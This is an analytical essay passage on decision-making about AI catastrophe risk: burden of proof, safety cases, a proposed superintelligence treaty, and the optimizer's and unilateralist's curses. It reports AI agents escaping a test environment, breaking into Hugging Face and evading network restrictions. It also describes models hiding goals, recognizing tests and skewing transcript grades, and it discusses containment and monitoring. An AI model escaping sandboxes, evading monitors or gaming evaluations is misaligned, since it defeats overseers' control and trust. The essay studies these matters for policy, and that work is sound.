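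The principle works best for religious and moral beliefs, where nobody expects evidence to settle the matter. But governments often restrict people because of predictions that experts dispute. A drug regulator, for instance, may keep a medicine off the market while scientists still disagree about its side effects. The principle also protects people from the state but doesn't cover what the state owes to people whom a company endangers. If an AI developer puts everyone at risk, the public could also say that it reasonably rejects the belief that justifies the risk.

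### Should developers have to prove safety?

Many people think that whoever imposes a risk on others should have to show that it is acceptable. Bengio applies this to AI. He observes that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system more capable than people will behave as its developers intend. Because so much is at stake, he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. In an earlier post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he would really like to be convinced of that.

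He answers several objections:

- **The danger is too far off.** Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place.
- **Companies will build safe systems anyway.** Companies do not bear the full cost of a global disaster. He compares them with fossil fuel producers and with the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.
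- **This is Pascal's wager.** AI researchers' median estimate in 2023, 5%, is far from tiny. The losses need not be infinite either, because lesser disasters would also be unacceptable.
- **There are no reliable numbers.** Bengio gives expert surveys some weight, as he would economists' long-term forecasts, but agrees that they cannot justify a policy alone. He would combine them with arguments that don't depend on numbers, such as that a person could deliberately give an AI system dangerous goals.

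These are good reasons to study the risk and prepare for it, but they do less to support a moratorium. Someone who opposes a moratorium only has to show that the probability is too low to justify one or that one wouldn't work, not that there is nothing to worry about. Bengio also says that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle when people are uncertain. But by the formula above, uncertainty favours an action only if it is likely enough to work and unlikely to cause a disaster of its own.

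The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the burden on developers much more firmly. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. The demand for public support partly answers Häggström's complaint about consent. But the statement gives no maximum probability of disaster and doesn't say how many scientists must agree for the consensus to be broad. If a determined minority could block consensus, the ban might never end, even if the risk became very small.

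Uncertainty weakens confident claims on both sides. If nobody can estimate the danger, calling it negligible is unjustified, and a developer can't defend a new system by pointing out that its critics have no reliable forecast. The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as stronger cyber defences, are meant to do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that governments should also make sure the policies would help if the risk is high.

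### Safety cases

Operators in some dangerous industries already have to show that their systems are safe. They do this with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

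A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to set the standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which the developer cannot show until people have decided what risk is acceptable. In 2025 Anthropic's safety plan had the same gap. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that the company promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the most immediate risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels".

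In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for one stage of development, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such training of a frontier model. The documents would cover three kinds of protection:

1. **Alignment training.** Developers look for flaws in the training tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, and they penalize models that exploit them. They also track whether models can tell that they are being tested.
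2. **Containment.** Developers train the model in closed computing environments, called sandboxes, and use partly trained versions of the model to search for ways out.
3. **Monitoring.** Automated systems watch for misaligned actions, and training pauses if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposal also requires a colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report on its possible flaws, which the team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

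Some of OpenAI's practices already put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one such rule. If a monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This applies the error-cost formula on a small scale, since a missed attack could do far more damage than losing some computing time to a needless pause.

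OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." It says making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because AI systems behave in new and complex ways each time they become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public.

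The evidence is also limited. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment. A case based on containment can show that a model would have trouble escaping, but not that it would behave well if it did escape. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that developers would work through a list of risks, which offers no protection against a risk nobody thought to list.

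Even a convincing safety case could be wrong. If the estimated risk is very low, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is flawed.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their systems pass a new level of ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. It suggests defining the levels mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify the company's perplexity figures. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the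 measure is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer that makes the argument, supplies the evidence and judges the result bears the burden of proof only in a weak sense.

### The evidence dilemma

AI can improve quickly, so governments may have to decide about a risk before there is much evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by an international panel that Bengio chairs, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready.

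The dilemma is worst when good evidence would arrive only with the harm. Governments can wait without losing much if a risk first causes small accidents, but with a sudden loss of control, the first clear proof might come too late for them to act.

The 2025 edition of the report described two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence appears, which leaves the burden of proof with whoever has to find the evidence of danger. The other is to make developers supply evidence of safety before they release a model, which moves the burden to them.

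In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments now, such as capability thresholds that trigger extra protections, and improve them as they learn, much as they release early versions of products. He asks critics to focus less on how rigorous the first versions are and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. This approach makes early action less burdensome, which lowers the standard of proof for it. But companies can also weaken their commitments when they revise them, and people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them.

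### What the 2026 incidents are evidence of

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

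People worried about AI see these incidents as early examples of the failures they predicted. Dario Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not*. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools that would "buy time to address emerging risks".

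Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the safety fears "made up", and that Chinese officials called them "fearmongering". A more detailed sceptical view is that the incidents were failures of computer security and show ordinary trial and error working. The companies had left gaps in their defences, people noticed what the agents had done, and engineers closed the gaps.

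The incidents should raise someone's estimate only to the extent that they were more likely if advanced AI is very hard to control than if it isn't. If she thinks they were ten times as likely in that case, an estimate of 0.02% should rise to about 0.2%, which is above a standard of 0.1%. If she thinks careless engineering would have caused them either way, her estimate should hardly change.

The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents don't always stay within the limits their developers set. They also weaken the claim that developers can reliably contain these agents, since the September escape came after OpenAI had tightened its security. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were not far more capable than people and did limited damage. Amodei's later essay combines both readings. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though thezvi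 complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

The incidents have also changed what some people expect developers to prove. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), says the public tolerates serious AI failures but not airline crashes. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, partly because OpenAI says AI could threaten humanity's survival. The researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and it only has to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow the training only if OpenAI could guarantee no interference with anyone else's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for all of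 it, but not if the damage might be unlimited.

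## What changes when the estimates are high?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 50% or 95% doesn't need much of the philosophy in the earlier sections. The expected loss is enormous even if future generations count for nothing, and the danger is too likely for any rule about tiny probabilities to apply. But she faces a harder decision about whether to build advanced AI at all, because if the risk is high enough, building it may not be sensible however much is spent on safety.

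### Ordinary self-interest

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. That is about 1% a year, which is more than the 0.78% of the world's population that now dies each year from all causes. A person who would otherwise live another 40 years loses about four of them in expectation. If a policy cut the risk by a tenth, her chance of being killed by AI within the decade would fall by one percentage point. Even if she cared only about herself, she could still want the government to adopt it.

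Self-interest gives her much less reason to work on the problem herself. In the earlier example with 10,000 contributors, each lowered the risk by one in a million, which is worth about 21 minutes of life to someone with 40 years left. So a high estimate gives selfish people a reason to support a collective effort, but also to leave the work to others. Self-interest doesn't always favour caution either, since Bostrom's 97% limit is also based only on the interests of people alive today.

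### Whether to build it

When the risk is low, safety measures are an extra cost on a project that most people think is worthwhile. When it is high, the project itself is in doubt. Let B be the value of advanced AI if it goes well, and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Building it is better than never building it only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L,

which means when p is below B/(B + L). If the benefit would be half as large as the loss, the limit is one-third. A research programme that removed half the danger would lower a 50% risk to 25%, which is under the limit. It would lower a 95% risk only to 47.5%. The programme would save more lives in the second case, if companies were going to build the system anyway, but building it would still be a mistake.

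The blogger Scott Alexander describes this divide in *Book Review* (2025). Moderates like him, who put the risk at about 5%, 15% or 30%, want to keep AI companies honest, study how AI systems form goals, and decide on stronger measures once the danger is clearer. MIRI, whose estimate he guesses is 95% to 99%, thinks this approach would give almost no protection. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over technical research, to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

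### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in a 2025 book for the public that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The Decoder quotes this thesis in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*.

They first argue that training could give AI systems goals their developers never intended. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them drives such as hunger and lust, and people can now satisfy lust while using contraception. In one of their stories, developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, and it ends up preferring strange strings of text to any human conversation. It hides this preference until it is superintelligent, then removes anyone in its way.

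The thesis is about what happens *if* someone builds such a system. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating that conditional risk from the overall risk. Someone who sees a 60% chance that anyone will build superintelligence soon, and a 95% chance of extinction if anyone does, has an overall estimate of 57% (if she ignores other routes to disaster). A government deciding whether to allow the project should use the 95%.

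### The proposed treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban superintelligence and many of the steps toward it, and it measures training by the number of arithmetic operations. They present the draft as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

| Activity | Rule |
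|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Needs no approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report it beforehand to a new international agency, which can refuse or pause it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in facilities that the agency monitors |
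| Research on better training methods or AI chips | Monitored or banned |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the ban would start at less than a tenth of that. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agency could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Members would first respond to violations with sanctions and similar measures. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb facilities, including those in countries that never signed. According to Alexander, the book says they should do so even if the other country threatens nuclear war.

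MIRI later drafted a version that begins with the United States and China. Its *Summary* describes them working up to the agreement through smaller steps, such as warning each other about major training runs. A country could leave with a year's notice, and during that year the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

The ban is meant to last decades. Yudkowsky and Soares tentatively suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer people can work on safety. A forum discussion of MIRI's draft, *New report*, covers the objections that the draft has no exit plan and that very fast progress might follow a 30-year pause. One participant replies that countries able to control the pace could still choose to go slowly later, which is fair as long as they keep that control. Alexander thinks the book spends too long on monitoring chips, which countries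 could manage if they agreed, and not long enough on how to get them to agree.

### Criticisms of their confidence

Several reviewers accept that AI is dangerous but not that disaster is nearly certain. One reason for doubt is that disaster requires five steps. Someone has to build a superintelligence, its goals have to be harmful, attempts to correct them have to fail, people have to ignore any early warnings, and the system has to be able to defeat everyone. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%. To reach 95%, the average step would need a probability of about 99%.

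Some critics think particular steps in the argument lack support. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and complains that it never fully explains some of its premises. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. A note added later mentions an experiment that may weaken this objection. Anthropic had AI models grade transcripts. When a bad grade would supposedly get the transcript's author punished, the models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When a good grade would bring the punishment, they gave good grades 3% of the time. The models seem to have been steering toward a fairly benign outcome, sparing the author punishment.

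The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that an overconfident person can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to discount his confidence, but it is weak evidence about whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intend.

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to a MIRI employee in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40%. He asks how anyone can be so sure that all current safety work will prove insufficient, even with help from AI systems about as capable as people. A commenter asks in return how anyone can be sure that work will be enough. Someone who can't answer either question should probably have an estimate well away from 0% and 100%.

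*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book by distinguishing its claim from how confident readers should be in it. The book argues that everyone would die, but not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. The distinction is sound, but the remedy would require giving up so much that governments still have to decide how confident to be.

How much the difference between 30% and 95% matters depends on the decision. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that he cared far more about agreement on monitoring computing power, and on whether a halt might be needed, than about the exact risk. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but pointed out that the book emphasized the stronger one. By the formula above, a 40% risk already rules out building if the benefit is half the loss. Near-certainty matters more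 when people decide whether anything short of a halt is worth doing. MacAskill favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines many small technical and political measures, including ways to slow AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares think small measures are nowhere near enough.

### When more danger makes effort less useful

The break-even formula assumed that a measure removes a fixed fraction of the risk, so that its value rises with the risk. Another model gives a different answer. The *odds* of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a given amount of effort always lowers the log-odds by 0.1. The probability then falls by approximately

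0.1 × p × (1 − p).

This is largest at 50% and shrinks toward zero at both ends.

| Risk before the effort | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 7.5 million |
| 10% | 0.86 | 69 million |
| 50% | 2.5 | 200 million |
| 95% | 0.50 | 40 million |
| 99% | 0.10 | 8.3 million |

On this model, someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 99% should think the same work has become about 24 times less valuable, which leaves it only slightly more valuable than at 1%.

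Effort can lose value this way when there are many separate risks. Suppose humanity faces ten independent disasters, each with a 37% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is about 1%. Eliminating one disaster raises that chance only to about 1.6%, because the other nine would probably still kill everyone. If that disaster were the only one, eliminating it would raise the chance of survival from 63% to 100%.

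A measure that deals with every danger at once is worth more when the estimated risk is higher. A treaty that reliably stopped anyone from building superintelligence would remove nearly all the risk from AI, so it would be worth more if that risk were 99% than if it were 50%. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares put so much hope in a halt. But the chance of getting countries to agree may be small, and one more campaigner may do little to change it.

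### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky had already used log-odds in a 1 April 2022 post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its pessimism was real. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not learn to make AI safe in time, and that people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. Doubling the odds adds one unit, even if the chance of survival still rounds to 0%.

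Yudkowsky's purpose was partly psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* explains that a person who wants only survival and expects to fail can change her psychology, her beliefs or her goal. He proposed changing the goal to something she could achieve, so she wouldn't be tempted to believe in false hopes.

The new goal favors the same actions as the old one, because whatever raises the log-odds of survival most also raises the probability most. But it is a poor measure of how much good someone has done. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one unit of dignity and saves an expected 80 million people. Raising it from 50% to 67% also adds about one unit, but saves an expected 1.3 billion. Consistent with the table above, Yudkowsky said that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he now allowed himself to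 try a little less hard.

Some readers took the post as a reason to give up. Yudkowsky had anticipated this and answered that accepting defeat would not improve the odds of survival. He also thought his view of AI might be wrong in some way that made survival easier, and that people could take advantage of this only if they had prepared.

One commenter objected that if the chance of success was so low, working on AI safety was a Pascal's mugging. The reply drew on an earlier essay, in which Yudkowsky rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes but defended small contributions to an effort with a serious chance of success. This defence is hard to reconcile with a post that puts the chance of success at about 0%. A MIRI colleague explained that the figure was meant loosely, and the commenter agreed to drop the objection if the chance was above 1%.

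Low odds can still be a reason to do something else. The same commenter calculated that spending $10 billion to lower the chance of 10 billion deaths by one in 10,000 would cost $10,000 per expected life saved, about twice what some global health charities spend to save a life.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish finds the talk of dignity depressing and likely to make people less effective. An "out" is a card that would win an otherwise lost game, and playing to it means choosing the moves that would pay off if it came. This may be better for morale, but it can also encourage people to assume whatever would make their plan work. Yudkowsky warned that the probabilities of such assumptions multiply. Three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true have less than a 1% chance of all being true.

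### If the estimate is wrong

High estimates justify measures that would be indefensible at low ones, so mistakes do more harm. Suppose bombing a data centre has a 50% chance of stopping whatever the data centre would have done, and a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 4 billion people, which is 200 million expected deaths. The strike then saves lives on average only if the chance that the data centre would kill all 8 billion people is above 5%. A leader who put that chance at 95% would expect the strike to save 3.8 billion people. If the true figure were 1%, the strike would on average save 40 million people and kill 200 million.

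Alexander's example of a harmful false alarm is the fear of overpopulation, which led governments to sterilize millions of people by force. He thinks it was reasonable to prepare for the danger but wrong to respond with violence. His example of the opposite mistake is the early weeks of COVID-19, when the media called the threat of a pandemic speculative. The treaty tries to limit the damage from mistakes by requiring evidence and milder measures before force. These requirements protect against acting on a false report about a data centre, but much less against a false belief that all such data centres are deadly.

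Even a peaceful halt could do harm. In his original review, quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill warns that stopping the leading developers could let others catch up, so more developers would be racing if the halt ended too soon. He also worries that fear of AI could lead people to concentrate its development in a few hands, making it easier for someone to seize power.

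MacAskill also worries about defeatism. People who hear that only an international ban can save them, and who think a ban is impossible, may conclude that nothing is worth doing. He met a potential donor who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor assumed "AI safety" meant stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to be asked. MacAskill suspects Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide shutdown, was a large part of the reason. But he doesn't think the danger of despair justifies misleading anyone about the risk. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, encouraging people to rely on small measures could be just as harmful.

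Despair can also make people reckless, because someone who expects to die anyway seems to have little to lose. Suppose a scheme has a 2% chance of saving everyone and otherwise ensures disaster. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 1% would think the scheme doubles it, but if the real chance was 90%, the scheme cuts it to 2%. Yudkowsky told his readers not to lie or break other ethical rules in the hope of saving the world, since such plans usually fail and make it harder for people to trust one another. In a discussion of his *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, a commenter who supported treaties backed by force similarly argued that accepting one extreme-sounding policy doesn't justify every other.

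## When does maximizing expected value lead to bad decisions?

People can calculate expected value correctly from their estimates and still choose badly, because the estimates contain mistakes and some ways of choosing favour the mistaken ones. This happens at probabilities of 10% or 51%, not just at the tiny probabilities of a Pascal's mugging. It affects both people who build AI and people who want to stop them.

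### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a donor compares ten research programmes, each of which would save 100 lives. Her estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 50 lives. The highest of ten such estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.54 standard deviations on average, so if she funds the programme with the highest estimate, she will expect it to save about 177 lives when it will save 100.

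*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people should expect the option they choose to turn out worse than estimated, even if their estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess is smaller when the options differ in true value, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007).

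If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the donor still does best to pick the highest, but she expects too much from it and so may pay more than it is worth. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, she may also pick the wrong programme.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a *prior*, a judgement of what such programmes usually achieve. In the simplest case,

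adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s²/(s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the programmes' true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimate. Suppose programmes usually save 10 lives per million dollars, and s is 10. A well-studied health programme has an estimate of 30 with an e of 5, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted estimate is 26. A speculative AI project has an estimate of 100 with an e of 50, so w is only about 0.04 and the adjusted estimate is 13. The health programme is therefore the better choice.

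This result depends on the prior. The formula assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, in which a project ten times better than average hardly ever occurs. If a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest, the formula shrinks good estimates too much. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from a whole group of options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a paper published a year later used the same approach. Estimating the prior this way is easier for health charities, which have measured results, than for AI safety projects, which mostly don't.

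### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five companies could each release a similar AI model, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one company releases its model. With ten companies, that chance is 65%.

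In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) stress that nobody in such a case needs to be selfish or biased. The most optimistic person decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not.

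AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes are not independent. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be only 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and 41%.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking something good. If a beneficial treaty needs the approval of all five parties, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. The curse is therefore a reason to avoid letting one party decide alone, whether to go ahead or to stop.

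One remedy is for each company to ask what it would believe if it knew all the others had decided against release. In a model where the value of a project varies as much as people's errors in judging it, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two actors should go ahead only if the project looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than neutral. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

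Another remedy is to defer to a shared decision, a policy "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought". If the five companies took a majority vote, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to under 1%, because at least three of them would have to be wrong. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until researchers agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

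A vote among the companies that can build advanced AI would be biased towards going ahead, because it would exclude people who could have acquired the means to build it but judged it a bad idea. It would also exclude the public, who share the risk.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The successes are also a poor guide to releasing a dangerous AI model, because leaking a document about a war could not have killed everyone who might learn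 from the mistake.

### Betting everything, repeatedly

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within the movement, described him in 2022 as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. In a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about its expected value. Bankman-Fried said yes and added that he felt very strongly about it.

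Cowen then described a repeated game in which each round has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried wondered whether a second Earth would double the value and how anyone would know the odds, but he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

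Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After 20 rounds, the expected value has risen by 49%, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51²⁰, about one in 700,000. Someone who maximizes expected value would keep playing, as in the game of ruin described earlier.

A gambler can avoid ruin by betting less. To maximize the average growth in the logarithm of her wealth, she should stake 2% of it each round at these odds, which leaves her with 98% after a loss. A society can't stake just 2% of humanity's survival, so it can only limit how many such gambles it takes and how dangerous each one is.

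FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and money laundering (McBain, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*). The interview shows how he thought about large bets, but not that this thinking caused the crimes, because being willing to take honest bets at 51% does not commit anyone to misusing other people's money.

### Breaking rules for a good cause

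Very large stakes can seem to justify breaking almost any rule. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, 8,000 of the people now alive, so a lie or theft that achieved this would seem justified. But nobody can check an estimate of one in a million, and the person making it may gain from the theft.

Suppose an executive considers secretly using customers' deposits to fund safety research. Success would do 100 units of good, and failure would do 500 units of harm to the customers and the reputation of the research. She puts the chance of success at 90%, so the expected gain is 40 units (90 − 50). But if people who feel 90% sure of such schemes succeed only 75% of the time, the average result is a loss of 50 units (75 − 125).

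People who sincerely want to help may still misjudge in their own favour. *Managing risks while trying to do good* suggests that one cause is status, which people often get for trying to do good before anyone has seen all the consequences.

The usual remedy is a *side constraint*, a limit on what someone may do in pursuit of a goal, even when she calculates that crossing it would have higher expected value. Many philosophers think people have rights that nobody may violate to produce a better overall outcome. Someone who cares only about results can also accept constraints, because if she knows she overrates her own schemes, she will do better by refusing all schemes of a certain kind.

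A strict constraint will sometimes forbid an act that would have saved lives, so many people would allow exceptions in emergencies. With AI, such exceptions could excuse almost anything, since people on every side of the debate believe that enormous stakes depend on what they do. The exceptions would be safer if people with nothing to gain had to agree to them first.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warned before FTX collapsed that maximization is perilous. In remarks quoted in *How to reform effective altruism after SBF (Vox interview)*, he recommends trying to do the most good "in moderation", which he thinks gets most of the benefit. He compares this to running, where a faster time is better but a runner can care about other things too. He has also never accepted that the value of future generations outweighs everything else, a claim that Shulman and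 Thornley say goes too far. He still considers the dangers of AI vastly underappreciated.

### Should a careful laboratory build first?

Some people argue that if dangerous AI systems are coming anyway, a careful laboratory should help to build them. The argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals will build similar systems about as soon, whatever the careful laboratory does.
2. By building such systems, the laboratory can reduce the danger in ways it could not otherwise.
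3. It removes more danger than it adds, including any it adds by making the race faster.
4. It will stay careful under pressure from competitors.

Karnofsky defends the second premise in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview in which he mentions that he is married to the president of Anthropic. A successful laboratory could fund safety research on the most capable models, develop tests for dangerous abilities and influence regulation. If it were the first to have very powerful systems, it could use them to make later systems safe instead of racing ahead.

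But he also thinks an AI company could do a lot of harm by giving everyone less time to prepare and by taking the place of someone who would have used the same money and talent better. A laboratory has to pursue some commercial success to have any influence, and he thinks the right balance is very hard to judge. He says he isn't telling people to start AI laboratories.

The first premise may need to be quite likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if advanced AI arrives soon and 6% if it arrives five years later. Suppose also that a careful laboratory, by building it, would ensure that it arrives soon but lower the risk from 10% to 9%. If q is the chance that rivals would have built it soon anyway, the risk without the laboratory is 10q + 6(1 − q) percent. This exceeds 9%, making it safer for the laboratory to build, only if q is above 75%.

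The premise that others will build powerful AI anyway can be true only because each company believes it. If five companies each build because the other four will, stopping alone may change little, although all five would be safer if they stopped together. A company that accepts this argument for building therefore has reason to support an enforceable agreement to stop, which would make the premise false.

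The physicist Joseph Rotblat followed similar reasoning. In 1939 he realized that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. According to Bostrom and his coauthors, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb.

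Defenders can reply that if several companies are already building similar systems, a careful company that withdrew would leave the field to the others. The unilateralist's curse hardly applies then, since no single company's optimism decides the outcome, but it applies fully to the first company that trains or releases something nobody else has. Companies also face the decision again with every generation of models, so small risks can add up.

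The people who judge these premises at a laboratory also gain money and influence if the answer is to build, so outsiders should look for evidence that does not depend on their sincerity:

- If a leading laboratory pauses for many months, rivals should catch up at about their previous pace if the first premise is right. If they slow down too, the laboratory was setting the pace. OpenAI's 11-day stop in September 2026 was too short to show much.
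- If the second premise is right, rivals should adopt safety methods that only a laboratory with the most capable models could have developed.
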